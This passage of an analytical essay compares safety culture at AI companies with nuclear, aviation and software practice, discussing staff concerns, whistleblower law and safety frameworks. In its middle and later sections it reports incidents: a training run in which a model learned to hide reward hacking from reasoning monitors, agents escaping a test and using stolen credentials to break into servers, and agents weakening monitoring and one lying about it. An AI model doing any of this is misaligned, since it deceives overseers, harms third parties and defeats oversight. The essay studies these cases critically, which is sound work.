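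Manheim also points out that people pay more attention to dangers they live with. A pilot is on board the aircraft, but many harms from AI would be rare, delayed by years, or borne by strangers. Other industries maintain their safety cultures through checklists and drills, which work for present dangers but are harder to design for future ones. AI companies have taken their habits from academia, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that want to "move fast and break things". He also argues that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals know that operations stop if there is a safety problem, whereas AI companies do not put safety above profit.

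Personal exposure to danger doesn't reliably make people careful, which weakens the objection about exposure. The lapses at Davis-Besse happened even though staff worked beside the reactor. In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one contributor described a high-containment laboratory where his wife had worked with the Covid virus. He said the scientists had taken about a month of safety training and passed an exam, yet put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits when the warning came on. The anecdote is second-hand, but it looks like a familiar case of the normalisation of deviance.

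The objection about profit is stronger, but it overstates how much the older industries put safety first. NASA and the Soviet grid both put output ahead of it. Kroll and colleagues say that nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safe practices. If so, AI companies may differ from nuclear operators mainly in not yet having had an accident like Three Mile Island. That is little comfort, since the point of borrowing a safety culture is to change before such an accident happens.

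Manheim proposes formal analysis of future risks, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), audits, and an effort to win over the industry's leaders. These measures address some of his objections better than others.

| Objection | Remedy that bears on it | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement on the risks | Risk analysis | Partly: it shows where people disagree, but does not settle who is right |
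| Harm comes later or to others | Red-teaming | Partly: staff see a failure for themselves |
| Few routines to practise | Regular red-teaming and audits | Largely |
| Habits from academia and start-ups | Winning over leaders | A little, and slowly |
| Profit ahead of safety | Audits; winning over leaders | Little, unless customers or regulators act on the results |

The last row shows the main difficulty. Manheim himself says that audits are most useful in companies that already care about safety, and that other companies treat them as a formality or cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests. He sees some near-term value in audits that make a company's poor safety common knowledge. Such audits could work, but they rely on outside pressure rather than the company's culture.

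### When borrowed practices do harm

Other contributors to LessWrong debated whether AI companies should model themselves on high reliability organisations. One warned that the attempt could backfire. If a company imports practices that are very expensive or do not fit its work, or if it cannot simulate the failures it fears, the likely result is the normalisation of deviance. Staff skip a rule that takes a day to follow and seems to protect against nothing. When nothing goes wrong, they learn that the company's safety rules are optional, including the few that matter.

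Another contributor gave the example of biological laboratories, some of which require anyone who gets a substance on their hands to wash them for a full 15 minutes. Researchers who know what they are handling conclude that the rule exists to protect the institution from blame, and they start to ignore such rules. The contributor suggested separating the rules that definitely matter from the rest. This is sensible, but it assumes that somebody knows which rules those are, and people in AI often disagree about that.

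The contributor who gave the first warning thought that most lessons from aviation would not transfer, because checklists suit work that people understand well, which AI research mostly isn't. He still considered a reporting culture and a just culture important, and they seem the safest things to borrow. A system for reporting near misses takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong.

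He was less convincing about expertise. He noted that in many air accidents the junior crew deferred too much to the captain, and took this as evidence against "deference to expertise", one of the five principles of high reliability organisations. But that principle means deferring to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank, so a captain should defer to a first officer who has noticed that fuel is low.

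The warning's point about simulation also applies less to AI than to nuclear power. A nuclear operator cannot melt a reactor core to see how the staff respond, but an AI developer can train a small model with a deliberate mistake in its reward and see whether anyone notices. However, the developer cannot be sure that a much larger model would fail in the same way.

Participants in the debate also disagreed about whether an organisation can have more than one top priority. Some argued that it cannot, because engineers told both to ship quickly and to improve reliability may do neither, using each goal as an excuse for missing the other. On this view, a company that made safety its top priority might never get started. Others had seen organisations manage several goals at once, and thought leaders could hold a few priorities in mind while giving their staff one. Large software companies have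 handled the conflict by agreeing in advance when one goal gives way to the other.

### Permission to object and power to decide

Kroll and colleagues use those companies to argue against the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of older industries to apply. Surprising behaviour is common in ordinary engineering. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode in a sensor circuit into a capacitor, and each control module then read the sensors differently. They see unexpected behaviour from an AI model as typical of any complex and poorly understood system. They think the belief that machine learning is unique has led developers to abandon ordinary practices, such as writing down what a system is required to do.

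The comparison with nuclear power and aviation goes too far if it implies that AI is no different. An engineer can explain a cracked diode by a known law of physics, but often has no equivalent explanation for a strange answer from a language model. The argument still holds even if AI isn't fully understood, because it relies only on the claim that organisations ignore warnings about AI for the same reasons they ignored warnings about other things, which seems right.

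They disagree with enthusiasts for safety culture mainly about what a culture is. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that engineers tend to treat culture as an operating system that a company can install. In their view, culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the pilot still has to do it. Whether such an objection succeeds depends on whether the organisation "agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive" or argues the matter afresh each time.

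Silicon Valley Bank shows the difference between finding a risk and acting on it. Its risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank heard this result, then changed a core assumption in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it.

Kroll and colleagues therefore want companies to appoint "curmudgeons", people whose job is to imagine the worst and attack unsupported claims of safety. They acknowledge Nemeth's finding that an assigned critic is less persuasive than a sincere one, and respond that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A critic without these gives a company only the appearance of scrutiny. The chief risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues'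 story was in much the same position as such a critic.

### The error budget

The software companies' arrangement is part of site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google popularized. Site reliability engineers keep large internet services running, and their central tool is the error budget.

Suppose a company decides that a service must work 99.9 percent of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the remaining 0.1 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure. While some of those minutes are left, developers may launch new features, which often cause faults. If an outage on the tenth day lasts 45 minutes, the allowance is used up and launches wait until the service is reliable again. An engineer who wants to delay a launch doesn't have to persuade a manager, because the company already decided the matter when it set the figure.

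The standard textbook on the subject says the error budget takes the politics out of these negotiations. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics earlier, to when leaders commit to a target. Leaders can usually still override the budget, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written analysis afterwards. That is an improvement on Challenger, where NASA managers could dispute the engineers' advice the evening before the launch.

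Site reliability engineering is also a partial answer to Manheim, because it developed in companies with start-up habits and its staff made caution routine. An informal study of Google employees who came from safety-critical industries found the same themes in both kinds of work, including disaster drills and thorough reviews after failures.

Kroll and colleagues identify two ways in which error budgets fall short as a precedent for safety. First, an error budget accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid certain losses altogether. A company can recover from 43 minutes of downtime, but there is no sensible monthly allowance for helping someone make a biological weapon. Second, the budget works because downtime hurts the company itself. Where the harm falls on others, leaders have less reason to set a strict target or keep to it, and Kroll and colleagues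 conclude that regulation must then bind them.

There is also a practical difference, because outages are frequent and easy to count and catastrophes are not. A company can learn something useful every month from a budget based on outages. An AI company would have to budget for something smaller and more common than a catastrophe, such as unexplained results in training, and hope that these are connected to the disaster it wants to prevent.

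### Two training runs

Two training mistakes show how well a questioning attitude works on this kind of evidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one of them. The team was training a language model to write text that people liked. Human raters compared samples, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and training rewarded the language model for text that the second model scored highly. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least.

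This would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to spot and fairly harmless, but the same bug also kept the text fluent. Raters had been instructed to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

Before starting a job, a nuclear worker asks what the most likely undesired consequence is. That question would have helped in the training run that Ziegler and colleagues described, in which the reward was accidentally reversed. Someone could have asked what the run would look like if the reward were backwards, scored one good and one bad sample to check, and asked who would be watching overnight. The raters could see that the samples were getting worse but had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested an equivalent of Toyota's andon cord, which lets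 any worker on a production line halt it. The existing model of safety culture fits this case well because everyone knew that the training should make the text more popular with the raters, and it was making the text less popular.

Google's case is harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports on a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

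During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement.

The change is larger than those percentages suggest, and the penalty mostly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts. If signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

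A good questioner would have asked whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or only mentioning them less in its reasoning. Answering this requires a measurement that does not depend on the reasoning, and a second run in which the reasoning is not penalised. Google had both. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

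Training an AI model can remove the warning sign that people are monitoring, whereas the boric acid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not become less visible because inspectors disliked it. A questioning attitude towards AI therefore needs something of the security mindset, even when nobody is attacking the system, because operators have to ask whether an instrument still measures what it did before.

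Both cases also show that AI developers lack an agreed limit at which someone must stop. A nuclear plant has an agreed safe operating state, with limits on pressure, temperature and leakage written into its licence. If the plant crosses one, the operators must act, whatever they believe about the cause. Such limits are not enough by themselves, because the unexplained leakage at Davis-Besse stayed below its limit for years, and the warning sign was that it was increasing. AI developers can already look for such increases by comparing a run with its own beginning, as Google did.

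A company could set a provisional standard. Before each run, its researchers could write down what they expect to see and what figure would halt the training, then treat that figure like an error budget. It would be partly a guess, because there is no agreed standard for judging whether a figure such as the 11.2 percent of hacks that were already silent at the start of Google's run is acceptable or alarming. Without a standard, a company used to 36 percent could easily take it as the normal starting point for its next model.

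## What happens when staff at AI companies raise concerns

A limit at which training must stop protects people only if the person who sees the company cross it can get the run stopped. For that to happen, someone has to notice the problem and voice it, the people in charge have to hear it, and the organisation has to let it change a decision. In earlier accidents, this process failed at different steps. At Davis-Besse, nobody understood what the rust meant. The crew near Portland voiced their worry about fuel, but the captain didn't take it in. Morton Thiokol's engineers got a hearing the evening before Challenger's launch, but the launch went ahead.

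Suppose each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time. About 41 percent of real problems would then change a decision. A perfect reporting hotline would fix only the second step, raising the figure to 51 percent.

### What companies promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned, 10 percent for barely acknowledging it and 50 percent for moderate detail. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may". Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent.

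Four of the criteria correspond roughly to the four steps.

| Step | What the criterion looks for | Best scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Awareness of risk in daily work | NVIDIA 75% | 8 of 12 at 10% or lower |
| Voiced | Safe ways to speak up | Anthropic and G42 90% | Most at 10% or lower |
| Heard | People whose role is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA 50% | 7 of 12 at 10% or lower |
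| Changes a decision | A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | 9 of 12 at 10% or lower |

Eight companies scored low on risk awareness, which Stelling and colleagues call risk culture, because their documents contain almost nothing about how staff are supposed to stay alert to risk. NVIDIA scored highest because it promises regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk.

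In SaferAI's ratings of how companies handle staff concerns, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, received the same score. Anthropic promised an anonymous channel to the executive responsible for its framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that executive. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. G42 earned its score with its own anonymous channel, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to refrain from retaliation.

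Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are weak evidence of culture. Some companies may do more than they publish and others less. xAI, for example, had committed to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. The ratings also record only whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can score as well as a good one.

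Companies can also rewrite their promises. In its February 2025 framework, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that had earned its high score and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

Companies also write their frameworks before any deadline tests their culture, and even these frameworks give managers a lot of discretion. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risks and advises its leaders, but its framework lets those leaders decide without the group. A board committee can review their decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if it learns of the problem in time.

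### Speaking out at OpenAI

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise. The terms had stopped people from voicing concerns after they left, which kept outsiders from learning how the company treated concerns raised by its staff.

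Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned that same month. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By his account, he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and had told them so, but they did not change course.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 is harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late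 August. News of the dismissals broke about a month later.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired gave their accounts within a day of each other (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

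Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can breach an information policy while doing legitimate safety work, especially if the policy conflicts with that work. Under James Reason's substitution test, the fault lies mostly with the policy if a colleague with the same duties and training would have shared the same material. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to apply the test.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote in their letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is more credible because they also praise the earlier culture, which they describe as one of open disagreement.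 They addressed the letter to bodies including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, the two bodies that earned OpenAI its best governance scores.

OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and a lab that leaked them would be dangerous in another way. But if staff cannot tell which conversations with outside investigators could get them fired, their safest course is to tell investigators less.

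### An appeal to nuclear standards

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, which Stelling and colleagues ranked second of the twelve frameworks. His judgment that OpenAI's "culture is broken" is therefore unusually good evidence that a company can have a highly ranked safety framework and still have a poor safety culture.

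Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He said this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026), and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI labs to work like nuclear plants and airlines, with slow planning and layers of redundant safeguards, so that ordinary human errors stay harmless. He argued that AI companies do not know how to work this way, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

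He is right that trial and error works only while the errors are tolerable, but it is less clear that other people know how to do what he wants. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, a report from the news agency AFP, records two of his other complaints: that the industry has not even defined what it means for an AI system to be aligned with human values, and that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. Nuclear engineers have no experience with either problem. They can teach AI companies to plan for human error and to demand proof of safety before proceeding, but not how to get reliable test results from a system that can detect the test.

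Robinson's criticism applies mostly to the first and last steps. A company that relies on trial and error notices many problems only after they have done damage, and one that "sprints from one launch to the next", as he put it, leaves little time to change plans when someone raises a concern. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

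Others shared Robinson's worry. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some internal models were too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the fear exists at both companies, but not how common it is. The report is evidence that staff have noticed something and are talking about it, at least to a journalist. It doesn't show that managers are ignoring them, since the models in question were still unreleased. But an unreleased model can still do harm, as when agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

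### When work stopped

A safety problem seems to have stopped at least one launch in 2026. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards, and that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had further safeguards. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public weeks later, by November.

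The Astra case is the best evidence that a concern at an AI company can get through all four steps. The decision fits what Altman had said a few weeks earlier in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. But it came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, including agents getting into US government websites without permission, so outside pressure may have contributed. The company also stopped the launch because of a failed test, and a test result has a standing that a worried engineer lacks because the company agreed beforehand that it would count. The case therefore provides little evidence of what would have happened if the model had passed every test and a researcher had still thought something was wrong.

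OpenAI has also begun to publish accounts of its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two more recent ones. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. That admission is a good sign, in contrast to Davis-Besse, where staff always had an explanation.

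These accounts are a start at near-miss reporting, though some of the events were more than near misses because agents got into other people's systems. The company also investigates itself and chooses what to publish and when, whereas pilots report to NASA, which has no stake in the airline's reputation. The timing matters to those affected. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September.

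The number of published cases does not measure safety. OpenAI may have nineteen reports because its agents misbehave more than its rivals' agents, or because it looks harder and admits more. If the public punishes the company that publishes most, others will learn to publish less, which is the problem that just culture was meant to solve for individual pilots.

### Legal protection

Whistleblowing laws mainly protect the second step. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law written for staff at companies developing the most advanced AI. It forbids these companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest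 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, which extends the law to the third step by requiring the company to respond.

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees. It may not help an engineer in San Francisco much, since national authorities and courts in Europe enforce it.

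American nuclear workers have had protection under federal law since 1978, and airline workers since 2000.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act |
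| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases |
| US nuclear law | Employees of plant operators and their contractors | Suspected breaches of nuclear safety law | The employer, the NRC and other authorities |
| US aviation law | Employees of airlines, manufacturers and their contractors | Suspected breaches of aviation safety rules | The employer or the federal government |

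SB 53 is much narrower than the two older American laws. An electrician at a nuclear plant is protected for reporting a wrongly wired pump and for refusing to do work that would break the law. SB 53 may not cover an engineer who builds products at an AI company. A safety researcher it does cover needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, but most of the anomalies a questioning attitude turns up are small and ambiguous at first. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but far fewer laws apply to AI developers than to reactor operators.

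Vague frameworks also leave employees with less to report. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. An employee can therefore report a broken promise to the state. But if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company doesn't violate it by failing to pause.

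SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, regardless of their content. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would go further by protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

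### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, the day the three dismissed researchers posted their letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*. That advice has considerable merit. Safety researchers give a company skill and credibility, which it can use to move faster. If their presence reassures regulators and the public without changing decisions, they are contributing to a kind of safetywashing, whatever their intentions. People who leave can also speak more openly, as Robinson did.

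The advice has drawbacks, though. Only insiders can see an unreleased model behave strangely, so a company that loses its most worried staff gets worse at noticing when one does. Their replacements may be more agreeable, as happened with the fictional chief risk officer. Departures can also intensify the race between labs. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI safety researchers who left over their concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Their company has the highest-rated framework of the twelve, but it is also OpenAI's biggest competitor, and its employees now report the same fears.

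Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, recently joined its board. In a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued as a private citizen that the labs should pause further progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. A director with this view is in a very different position from a researcher who shares it, because the board can overrule management.

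Whether to stay or resign depends on where the process for handling concerns is failing and what the person can do about it. Someone who spots problems that colleagues miss, and usually gets them fixed, probably does more good by staying. Someone whose managers have listened carefully and said no several times has less to lose by resigning, if they are free to explain why they left. Resigning quietly is the worst option, because the company loses a critic and the public learns nothing.
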